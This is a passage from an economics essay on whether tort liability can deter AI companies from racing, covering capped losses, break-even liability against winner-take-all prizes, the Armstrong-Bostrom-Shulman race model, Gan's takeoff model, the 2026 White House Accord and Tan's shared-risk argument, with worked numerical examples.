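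But a company can also go bankrupt because it earns too little. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, if this danger outweighs the danger from lawsuits, the company takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take, because spending on precautions brings it closer to running out of money. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position. They are losing money quickly and need rapid growth to keep their investors, so they worry more about falling behind a competitor than about a rare accident. A winner-take-all expectation makes this worse, because a company that believes the losers will get nothing has no future profits to protect unless it wins.

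Once the claims against a company exceed its assets, its owners gain nothing from caution. Suppose an accident leaves a company with $100 billion in assets and $250 billion in claims against it. If it takes no risks, the claimants get the $100 billion and the shareholders get nothing. Its managers could instead spend the whole $100 billion rushing out a new model that has a 10% chance of bringing in $400 billion and a 90% chance of bringing in nothing.

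Economists call this kind of bet gambling for resurrection. It is a bad investment, returning only $40 billion on average, but if it succeeds, the company can pay the claimants in full and leave $150 billion for the shareholders. The shareholders' expected holding therefore rises from nothing to $15 billion, while the claimants' expected recovery falls from $100 billion to $25 billion.

An AI company could have plenty of time for such a gamble, because tort claims can take years to reach a judgment. A bankruptcy court could stop the managers from staking everything on a new model, but only once the company had entered bankruptcy. Until then, the threat of a ruinous judgment could make the company hurry, which is the behaviour that liability was meant to discourage.

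### Who decides to gamble?

The argument so far assumes that shareholders make every decision, but managers may be more cautious than shareholders want. Jensen and Meckling note that bankruptcy can cost managers their jobs, which matters most if they earn more than they could elsewhere or have skills that only one firm needs. This fear is probably weaker in AI, where a manager who bankrupts a company by taking a large risk may have another job within weeks. Other laboratories want the same skills, and Trout points out that California, where much of the industry's staff works, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

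Companies can weaken their managers' caution further by paying them in share options, which let the holder buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose the company choosing between the two strategies has given an executive options on 1% of its shares, at a price that values the company at $150 billion. The careful strategy leaves the company worth $150 billion, so the options are worthless. If the faster strategy succeeds, the company is worth $400 billion and the options bring in $2.5 billion. If it fails, the executive loses nothing, so the faster strategy is worth $1.25 billion to the executive on average.

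Founders usually own shares outright and often have most of their wealth in one company, which gives them a financial reason to be more careful than their staff. Their control can also let them stick with a cautious decision when investors are impatient. But a founder who mainly wants influence over general AI, or wants to keep it from a rival, may care little about money.

An investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies can easily survive the failure of one, and so has less reason than a founder to object to a gamble with a good average return. Limited liability protects large investors too, so a judgment that bankrupted Anthropic would generally cost Google and Amazon no more than their stakes in it.

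Diversified investors, however, may also own companies that an accident would damage. In the example, the faster strategy gains the shareholders $50 billion on average and leaves $150 billion of harm unpaid. An investor with 1% of the AI company gains $0.5 billion. If the investor also owns 1% of other businesses, and those businesses suffer a third of the unpaid harm, the gain disappears. If they suffer more than a third, the investor should want the AI company to be careful. Whether such investors restrain the company depends on their noticing the connection and having enough votes to act on it, and founders' control makes those votes harder to get.

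### Can capped losses increase spending on safety?

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, found an exception to Shavell's result. Shavell assumed that care, such as paying attention while driving, takes effort but no money. Beard showed that when care costs money, an injurer who might go bankrupt may take either too little care or too much.

Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain why in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. If an accident bankrupts a company, the claimants take everything it has left. The owners would then have lost any dollar the company spent on safety anyway, so in that case the dollar cost them nothing. If the chance of an accident is p, a dollar of precautions therefore costs the owners only 1 − p dollars on average. The company minimises x + p(x)(A − x), where x is its spending on care and A − x is the assets it has left to pay damages.

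This discount can be large when accidents are common and precautions work poorly. Suppose the chance of an accident is 0.5 × e^(−x/20), where x is spending on precautions in billions of dollars. An accident would cause $60 billion in damage, and the company has $55 billion. A company that could pay in full would spend $8.1 billion on precautions, but this company spends $9.8 billion, which is more than it should.

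The effect nearly vanishes for the rare, very large accidents that matter most here. In the earlier example, the company with $100 billion faces a 5% risk, so its discount is about five cents on the dollar. It raises its spending from $3.47 billion to $3.54 billion, while the ideal is $15 billion. Trout, following Shavell, also concludes that Beard's effect does little to offset the problem for unlikely catastrophes. He adds that it applies only to precautions that make accidents less likely, not to those that make them less severe.

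Beard's discount need not favour safety either, because a company can get the same discount on racing. A company that spends a dollar on training a bigger model also leaves a dollar less for claimants, unless they can seize and sell what it bought. They could sell a data centre, but much of AI companies' spending goes on rented computing power and salaries, which leave nothing to seize.

### How much could an AI company lose?

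Liability works as intended when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. In the first example, a company with $1,000 billion would spend $3.5 billion on precautions if it faced damages of $100 billion, and $11.5 billion if it faced damages of $500 billion. Large companies do respond to the threat of liability. According to *Liability and organizational choice* (2002), oil companies contracted out less of their work after the Exxon Valdez spill led to heavier liability, even though using contractors with few assets is one way to avoid paying for accidents.

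Trout asked whether the leading AI developers could pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. He was confident that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. He thought many start-ups would go bankrupt, though OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, so the claim would have equalled a third of its value. In November 2026, its price range implied a valuation of about $1.02 trillion, and the same claim would be about 2% of that.

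Trout had previously treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other distortions matter more. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He suspects not, and gives more weight to the race for market share and the fear of falling behind. But an answer based on intuition can't establish whether the companies could pay for a disaster much larger than $20 billion.

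In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and suggests that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. A company worth $1 trillion could pay about 6% of that sum. In the worked example, it would accept a 0.5% risk of such a disaster, whereas a company that had to pay in full would reduce the risk to about 0.03%.

Disasters of that size may be much rarer than accidents an AI company could pay for, but they can account for most of the harm. Suppose nine accidents in ten do $100 billion of damage and the tenth does $10,000 billion. The average damage is then $1,090 billion, but a company with $1,000 billion pays only $190 billion on average. It can fully compensate the victims of nine accidents in ten, yet it pays for only about a sixth of the harm it can expect to cause. In the example, it would spend $6.7 billion on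 precautions instead of $15.4 billion and run nearly six times the ideal risk.

A company valued near $1 trillion also doesn't necessarily have $1 trillion to pay out. The valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and a company would struggle to sell anywhere near that many shares at once, particularly just after a disaster. Trout observes that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly intangible, such as algorithms and staff knowledge, and these may lose much of their value in a bankruptcy. Suppliers could compete with the victims for what remains, since some would presumably demand compensation if a company like Anthropic broke its long-term contracts for computing power.

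Still, a collapse in share value hurts the owners even if the victims receive little. Suppose an accident does $1,000 billion of damage and drives away so many customers that the company's value drops from $1,000 billion to $100 billion, which the victims then collect. The owners lose all $1,000 billion, so they have reason to spend the full $15 billion on precautions. But liability adds little to this incentive. If nobody could sue, the owners would still lose $900 billion, and they would spend $14.5 billion.

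A company may keep much of its value after an accident if the victims are strangers. Trout argues that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that hurt a company's own customers than accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers can take their business elsewhere. If customers stay after an accident that hurts outsiders, the company remains valuable and could sell new shares to pay the victims, which would reduce the value of the existing shares. The owners can lose most of what they have whether the company's value collapses or it sells new shares. The value of their shares is therefore a better guide to how strongly the risk of an accident would deter them than the company's cash, which is a better guide to what the victims would quickly receive.

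What a company can be made to pay depends on its value when a court orders payment, and in a winner-take-all race this could be enormous or close to zero. Compare a company that is sure to have $400 billion by then with one that has a 20% chance of $2,000 billion and an 80% chance of nothing. Both have $400 billion on average. If each faces a claim of $1,000 billion, the first will pay $400 billion. The second will pay $1,000 billion if it has won and nothing if it has lost, or $200 billion on average. In the worked example, the second company would spend $6.9 billion on precautions instead of $10.4 billion and run twice the risk.

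## How large must liability be to outweigh a winner-take-all prize?

A company that could pay every claim against it may still race, because a better chance of winning can be worth more than the extra damages it expects to pay. Suppose an AI company is competing for a prize of $1,000 billion. It has a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing serious harm if it goes fast, compared with 30% and 1% if it goes carefully. Speed adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning, which is worth $200 billion, and 4 points to its chance of causing harm.

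Break-even liability is the judgment at which the two strategies are worth the same to the company. Here 4% of the judgment has to equal $200 billion, so the judgment has to be $5,000 billion, or five times the prize. In general,

break-even liability = gain in the chance of winning × prize ÷ added chance of harm

If a court would award $5,000 billion, the company expects to make $250 billion whether it goes fast or carefully. If the court would award only $1,000 billion, the company expects $450 billion from going fast and $290 billion from going carefully, so the threat of being sued barely affects its choice.

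The size of the prize is one of three numbers in the formula. With the same prize and danger as before, break-even liability would be $500 billion if speed raised the chance of winning from 30% to just 32%.

| Prize | Points that speed adds to the chance of winning | Points that speed adds to the chance of harm | Break-even liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | 20 | 4 | $5,000 billion |
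| $1,000 billion | 2 | 4 | $500 billion |
| $10,000 billion | 2 | 4 | $5,000 billion |
| $100 billion | 20 | 4 | $500 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 20 | 2 | $10,000 billion |

Company leaders can believe the prize is enormous and still have little reason to hurry if they think a few months' difference won't decide who wins it. The short leads of 2024 to 2026 suggest that a company can fall behind and recover, which would make the gain from speed small. But leaders who think the last lead before general AI will be permanent would expect to gain much more from speed.

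The last row of the table shows that when speed adds less danger, it takes a larger liability to make the company slow down, because the company would pay the judgment less often. Break-even liability also rises if victims struggle to prove their case. If only half of the harms led to a judgment, the figure in the first row would double to $10,000 billion.

### Why paying for all the damage may not be enough

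A company that pays in full for the damage it does will take a risk only if its own benefit is larger than the harm. This is good for everyone as long as the company's benefit is also a benefit to society, but in a race much of the benefit comes at a rival's expense.

Suppose the company has one rival and the prize is worth $1,000 billion. Each company has a 50% chance of winning if both go at the same pace. If one goes faster, its chance rises to 70% and the other's falls to 30%. Going fast therefore raises a company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points whatever its rival does, but it also raises its chance of causing harm from 1% to 5%. If both go fast, each still has a 50% chance of winning and is more likely to cause harm, so both would be better off if both were careful, however small the judgment. But neither will slow down alone if the judgment is less than $5,000 billion.

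Suppose a serious accident does $1,000 billion of damage and the company responsible pays all of it. By going fast, a company adds $40 billion to its expected damages and takes $200 billion of expected winnings from its rival. It gains $160 billion, while the company, its rival and the victims together lose $40 billion. Customers may benefit from getting the technology sooner, which would count in favour of speed, but this benefit may be smaller than the company's gain from overtaking its rival.

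A court would have to award five times the actual damage to deter the company. Punitive damages could in principle reach that level, if courts allowed so high a multiple. A limit on the company's losses would make it even harder to deter, but the company here is assumed to pay everything it owes.

### Would confiscating the prize deter the winner?

One reply is that a company that wins a prize this large will be rich enough to pay for the harm it did, and a court could even take the whole prize. This section assumes for now that the court could force a dominant winner to hand it over, which is a separate problem.

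Suppose too that a company is equally likely to cause harm whether it wins or loses. If it goes fast, it wins 50% of the time and keeps the prize in 95% of those cases, so going fast is worth $475 billion. Going carefully is worth 30% × 99% × $1,000 billion, or $297 billion. Confiscation reduces the value of going fast by only $25 billion. Going carefully would be worth more only if the chance of harm from going fast exceeded about 41%.

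A bigger prize doesn't change this threshold, because the amount confiscated grows in proportion to the amount the company could win. If the prize were $10,000 billion, speed would be worth $4,750 billion and care $2,970 billion. The threshold depends on how much speed improves the chance of winning. If speed raised that chance from 30% to only 32%, confiscation would deter the company once the chance of harm passed about 7%.

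Confiscation is weak partly because it takes nothing from a company that causes harm and loses the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game with a similar feature. A setback can cost the winner everything it has earned, but a company that finishes behind keeps its earnings however unsafe it was. The result is similar if only the winner's system is powerful enough to do serious harm. Every accident then costs the company the prize, but speed is still worth $450 billion, compared with $290 billion for care. The chance of harm would have to exceed 21% for care to be worth more.

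A court could also take the company's other assets. In the original example, where accidents are independent of winning, this would deter the company only if it owned another $4,450 billion. A winner's wealth makes victims much more likely to receive compensation, but it does much less to slow the company down beforehand.

### Racing to the precipice

So far the company's chances of winning and of causing harm have been fixed numbers. In practice they depend on how much risk its rivals take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this dependence.

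Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

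A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures how close the race is to winner-take-all, whether the teams are competing for money or distrust each other.

Consider first the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in n if there are n teams. The benefit and the cost balance when

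s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take more precautions when capability matters more, because skimping gains them less. They take fewer when they dislike each other's success more or when there are more of them.

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.3, and would do so because a nearly 30% chance of success is better than losing, which gives it nothing. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to make overtaking not worthwhile. With enmity of 0.5, it could stay at 0.4. A narrow lead is therefore very dangerous, even though the leader still wins.

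Armstrong and colleagues also study the case in which each team knows only its own capability, where the weaker teams take the most risk. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
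| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here, although adding teams can reduce the risk in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger, because a divided industry shifts its resources from safety to speed. It finds that above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving general AI has a negative expected value for them.

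Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams have no information, because a team that can't tell whether the race is close has no reason to react to a close race. But this result assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time and respond to each other. If they can hide new capabilities until release, slowing down together becomes harder to sustain, because one firm can build a larger lead before the other reacts. AI companies do adjust their pace, so the later model is probably the better guide to the effect of information.

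### Adding liability to the model

In the 2013 model, the winner loses the prize if its AI causes a disaster, much as it would under confiscation. With five teams and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is still at least 60%. The disaster Armstrong and colleagues have in mind may leave nobody able to confiscate the prize, but the same payoffs can describe a smaller disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) suggest in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a disaster might lead to a complete ban on the technology, which would also leave every company with nothing.

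A liability term would make the winner's payoff after a disaster negative instead of zero. Suppose the winner then has to pay a judgment worth ℓ times the prize, and can do so. This gives it two reasons to be safer. A disaster now costs it 1 + ℓ instead of 1, and winning is less attractive in the first place because it brings the risk of having to pay. In the case where nobody knows any capability and enmity is 1, the two effects give

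s = μ/n + ℓ/(1 + ℓ)

up to a maximum of 1. With five teams and μ of 2, a judgment of half the prize would raise safety from 0.4 to about 0.73 and cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 27%. A judgment of one and a half times the prize would make the teams completely safe. Ten teams would need a judgment of four times the prize.

Five teams need a smaller multiple than the company in the first example because added risk raises their chance of winning by less. Starting from full safety, each percentage point that one of the five teams adds to its chance of causing a disaster raises its chance of winning by 2.5 points, compared with 5 points in the first example. The multiples are much too sensitive to these assumptions to guide courts, but liability has to grow with the advantage that a company gets from each extra bit of risk.

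Bova and colleagues study another way to change the payoffs, called a windfall clause. Companies promise in advance that the winner will donate a fixed share of any extremely large profits to good causes, whether or not it has an accident. If every company values the donations as much as its own success, pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity. With five teams that know each other's capabilities, this would cut the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%.

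The pledge works because the losers also benefit from the donations, which makes losing less bad. If the companies disliked the good causes as much as they dislike a disaster, the pledge would shrink the winnings and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion. It would then have no effect on safety in this model, just as a bigger prize left the threshold for confiscation unchanged.

A smaller prize does help when the judgment is a fixed sum. If the company in the first example had to give away half its prize, break-even liability would fall from $5,000 billion to $2,500 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly calls liability and prize-sharing complementary, because liability raises the cost of releasing an unsafe system and sharing the prize reduces the reward for being first.

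### How long would a racing laboratory wait?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) tries to quantify the pressure to hurry. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A larger share gets the laboratory to the end of the period sooner, but leaves less time for safety research to make the later, more dangerous systems safer.

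A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys what all three have at stake. If they avoid one, each keeps the ordinary value of its business and one also wins a prize. If all three arrive together, each has a one-third chance of winning, while a laboratory that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance. The first to arrive doesn't always win because customers may later switch to a better model.

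Gan then asks how much safer a month's delay must make the takeoff before a laboratory will accept it. He measures the gain in safety by the fall in cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same pace for all three laboratories, they gain as a group from any month of delay that lowers the hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory will wait a month only if the delay lowers the hazard by 8.3 points.

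Three things make up the racing laboratory's hurdle:

- Waiting postpones its income, which accounts for 0.25 points. This is the only cost that matters under a common rule.
- It bears only a third of the losses that its own speed may cause the three laboratories, which adds 0.50 points.
- Waiting gives its rivals a better chance of the prize, which adds 7.5 points. Under a common rule nobody gains or loses ground, so this cost disappears.

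The racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes their joint profits extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, they would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

Speed matters in the model, as it does in the simpler example. If a head start affected the odds of winning only half as strongly, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value would have the same effect, because the incentive to hurry depends on that share multiplied by the strength of a head start's effect on the odds.

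### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

The contest for the prize accounts for most of the racing laboratory's hurdle, but its share of the danger is harder to determine. If Gan stops speed from affecting who wins, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%. A common rule lowers it to 6%, so removing the contest achieves 91% of the same reduction, and the contest seems to explain nearly all of the danger.

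But he can also start with the other problem, by making each laboratory count all the losses its research may cause the three laboratories, instead of only a third of them. This alone lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the gap if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, an average of 65%.

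The order matters because the two problems make each other worse, and together they make the laboratories race faster than either would alone. Ignoring two-thirds of the losses makes a laboratory more easily tempted by the prize, and chasing the prize increases the damage it does by ignoring them.

Gan describes his inputs as illustrative, and his results depend heavily on them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements about a scenario. He also assumes that racing laboratories would use half their computing power for research, then calculates how much a head start must affect the odds for them to do so. The 8.3 points therefore follow from that assumption and are not evidence of how hard any real company is racing.

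If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 points to 1.7. The contest's share of the danger is then 69% or 20% depending on the order, and 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, the laboratories would exceed the assumed pace even without a contest, so no effect of a head start on the odds could explain that pace. Surveyed AI researchers typically put the risk at 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but readers who think the danger is small have less reason to accept his numbers.

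His payoffs do not include liability, but one of his calculations resembles it. If a laboratory had to compensate its two rivals for the stakes its catastrophe destroyed, it would take into account roughly all of the three laboratories' losses. In that case, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. This is a large improvement, but the prize still makes the laboratories go much faster than they would under a common rule.

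By the same equation, a racing laboratory would choose to slow to the common pace only if it stood to lose about 33 times its stake in a catastrophe, because its hurdle is 33 times as high as the common one. It already loses its stake once, so liability would have to add 32 times that amount, but the catastrophe would leave the laboratory with nothing to pay it with. Liability could come closer to working for accidents that leave the company intact, but Gan does not include these in the model.

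### What the White House Accord changes

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time (Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*).

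Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the race in his model. The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each laboratory gains as much as before by hurrying. Even if its four steps became law, each laboratory could still choose its own pace.

The Accord could still reduce the danger by making laboratories put more effort into safety. If every laboratory raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but the laboratories would respond by racing harder, raising the share they use for research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4%. Gan doesn't model the audits, so his results can't show how many problems they would catch.

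The same offsetting effect appears in the break-even formula. Suppose audits halved the chance of harm in the first example, to 2.5% for the fast strategy and 0.5% for the careful one. Speed would then add only 2 percentage points of risk instead of 4, so break-even liability would double to $10,000 billion. Better safety practices are still worth having, but they can raise the liability needed to slow a company down.

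A voluntary promise by one company to slow down would achieve much less than a rule binding every company. If one of Gan's three laboratories slowed to the common pace, the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three. A liability rule that deterred only one company would presumably have a similarly limited effect.

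The Accord may affect liability indirectly. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. A court deciding a negligence case might therefore ask why a developer had no outside auditor. But the resulting standard of care would concern audits and controls, since the Accord doesn't address speed. A company could meet that standard in full, release its model months earlier than it otherwise would have, and still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

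## Does a catastrophe that strikes every competitor deter any of them?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), the finance scholar David Tan argues that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, making it worse gives none of them a reason to wait. One would expect the opposite, because a company that caused a worldwide catastrophe would suffer along with everyone else, so its leaders might slow down out of self-interest even if nobody could ever sue them.

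### Why the shared loss cancels out

Tan models two players competing to deploy general AI. He has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning also works for two companies. The player that deploys first, the leader, invests I. With probability π the AI is safe and creates value V, and the other player, the follower, gets a share S of it. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

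leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower has deployed nothing but faces the same expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D. Each player wants to lead as soon as leading is worth more than following, and the catastrophe drops out of that comparison because it appears in both payoffs. The players therefore race to deploy once V reaches

I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose deployment costs 1 unit of money and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each player 10, and the follower gets none of the AI's value. Both players then want to lead once the AI is worth 1.25. If it is worth 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a player who thinks the other is about to deploy gains 0.6 by going first. If a catastrophe cost each player 100 instead of 10, the expected losses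 would be 19.4 and 20, and a player would still gain 0.6 by going first.

Tan compares this competitive threshold with two others. Counting its own loss in a catastrophe, the leader breaks even only if V reaches [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]. Deployment benefits the two players as a group only if V reaches [I + 2(1 − π)D] ÷ π, because a catastrophe harms both.

| Value the AI must reach | If D is 10 | If D is 100 |
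|---|---|---|
| For each player to want to go first | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| For the leader to break even | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| For the two players to gain as a group | 6.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 3.75 the "suicide region", since players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse because the same decision does more damage, not because anyone deploys sooner.

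The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability doesn't cancel completely, because a player whose AI is unsafe also doesn't win the prize. If the chance of safe AI fell from 80% to 50%, the competitive threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that the world survives, would do little to slow the race. Within his model, he is right if the disaster only convinces the players that the next one could be worse. If it convinced them that their AI would probably fail, they would have some reason to wait.

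### Liability that only the leader pays

A cost that falls on the leader alone does not cancel. Suppose the leader has to pay a judgment L if its AI proves unsafe, and the loser still gets no share. The competitive threshold becomes

[I + (1 − π)L] ÷ π

In the example, liability of 5 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, and liability of 20 raises it to 6.25, the level at which deployment benefits the players as a group. Tan concludes that liability should equal 2D, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe.

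The figure is 20, even though the leader already bears a loss of 10 itself, because the leader would suffer that loss even if it waited and the follower deployed. Its own loss therefore gives it no reason to wait, and liability has to replace both that loss and the follower's loss of 10. A judgment of 10 would raise the threshold only to 3.75.

The factor of two comes from counting only the two players. If the catastrophe also did 100 in damage to the rest of the world, the socially best threshold would be 31.25 and liability would have to be 120. Tan's rule therefore amounts to charging the leader for all the damage, including the damage to itself.

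In the previous section's example of two rival companies, deterrence required a judgment of five times the damage. Tan's figure is lower because he treats all of V as new value, whereas much of a company's gain from racing may come at its rival's expense. He recognises this problem in a caveat, which says that a leader might deploy anyway and treat the liability as a reasonable price for "total strategic dominance".

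His formulas give the loser a payoff of zero if the leader's AI is safe, which leaves out any harm from being dominated. Suppose that harm is 5. Each player then has another reason to go first, so with liability of 20 the competitive threshold falls from 6.25 back to 1.25. Deployment also becomes less beneficial overall, which raises the socially best threshold to 11.25. Liability would have to be 60 to make the two thresholds equal.

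### When does the leader forfeit its money?

Nobody could collect a judgment after a global catastrophe, so Tan would make the leader hand over collateral before it deploys. His paper gives two accounts of when the leader loses it. According to the text, the leader forfeits the collateral if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the AI turns out to be unsafe. But the formula multiplies the collateral by 1 − π, so the leader forfeits it only if the AI is unsafe.

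Under the formula, the leader expects to lose its collateral in one case out of five, so the collateral has to be 20 to raise the threshold to 6.25. If forfeiture is certain, the threshold is (I + L) ÷ π, and collateral of 4 is enough to reach 6.25.

Certain forfeiture also works better for the worst disasters. Money would mean little to a leader after the collapse of civilisation, so the prospect of losing it then would deter nobody. A leader that forfeits its collateral in every case still feels the loss in the 80% of cases where the AI is safe. Even if only those cases count, collateral of 5 is enough in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up 2D if D were the cost of global ruin, and he thinks the scheme would work best for severe but survivable accidents. Following his text instead of his formula would cut the collateral in the example from 2D to two-fifths of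 D, but that is still far more than anyone owns if D is the cost of global ruin.

Under the version that penalises a missing certificate, however, a leader that obtains one forfeits nothing and deploys at the ordinary competitive threshold. This may be acceptable if the certificate is reliable. If a certified AI is 99% safe and everything else in the example stays the same, the players would deploy at 1.01 when they should wait until 1.21, a much smaller error than deploying at 1.25 instead of 6.25. If the certifier approves systems that are only 80% safe, the scheme achieves nothing.

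Tan also claims that liability deters disasters that nobody would survive. He appeals to Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot assign reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes. A leader in this position can't tell whether an unsafe AI would cause a survivable disaster or an existential one. Tan argues that the leader therefore can't reasonably ignore the existential one, and that the threat of liability makes both less likely.

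The sound part of this argument doesn't depend on uncertainty. If the same flaws can cause both survivable and existential disasters, a leader that fixes them to avoid paying for the survivable ones also makes the existential ones less likely. How strongly liability deters the leader still depends on how often it expects to pay. Suppose the leader would have to pay 20 after a survivable disaster and nothing that matters to it after an existential one. The competitive threshold is then 3.75 if half of all disasters are survivable, but 1.75 if only one in ten is.

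A leader who cannot choose between these figures has no particular reason to act on the higher one. A leader who plans for the worst will think about an existential disaster, after which liability is irrelevant. Tan's formulas don't address this problem, because they assume the leader knows the probability of safe AI and can calculate averages. The claim becomes unnecessary if a missing certificate is enough to forfeit the collateral, since the leader then loses it regardless of what kind of disaster follows, or whether one follows at all.

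### Believing that a rival is more dangerous

The two players have been equally safe so far. Tan also considers a player who thinks its own AI has a higher chance of being safe than its rival's. Waiting now seems riskier than leading, and the competitive threshold falls to

[I − D × (own chance of safe AI − rival's chance)] ÷ own chance

A player who puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 75% will deploy once the AI is worth 0.63, half the earlier threshold. If it puts the rival's chance at 70%, the threshold is zero, so it would pay the full cost of deploying a worthless AI to stop the rival from deploying first.

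Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It increases with D, so the people who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals have the strongest reason to hurry. A warning shot could therefore speed up the race. Each player can believe the other's system is less safe even if the two are equally safe, in which case both hurry because of a false belief.

This makes liability less effective. When the player in the example puts its rival's chance at 70%, liability of 20 raises the threshold to 5 instead of 6.25. If each player would lose 100 in the catastrophe, the same liability leaves the threshold at zero. Confidence in its own system also makes a player expect to pay less often. A leader that thinks its AI is 95% safe expects to pay a judgment of 20 only once in twenty deployments, even if it would actually have to pay once in five.

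### What if waiting makes a catastrophe less likely?

The shared loss cancels because Tan assumes that a player who waits faces exactly the same risk of catastrophe as a player who leads. If waiting lowers the risk, the result reverses, and a worse catastrophe deters more. In general, a player wants to go first once V reaches

[I + D × (risk if it leads − risk if it waits)] ÷ π

The table keeps the risk from leading at 20% and changes the risk from waiting.

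| Risk of catastrophe if the player waits | Threshold if D is 10 | Threshold if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.63 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 15% | 1.88 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 0% | 3.75 | 26.25 |

If D is 100, a player whose waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points will hold off until the AI is worth six times as much. Tan uses the case in the last row to explain why nuclear deterrence is different. A country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue, so it avoids the catastrophe by waiting, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to start one.

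Waiting could help in his model, because he assumes that AI becomes safer the longer players spend on safety research, though each extra year helps less than the one before. If two years of research made the AI 80% safe, three years would make it about 91% safe. But he derives the competitive threshold by comparing the leader and the follower at the same moment. A player who waits gains nothing from further research, because its rival immediately deploys an AI that is 80% safe.

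### A rival that might also hold back

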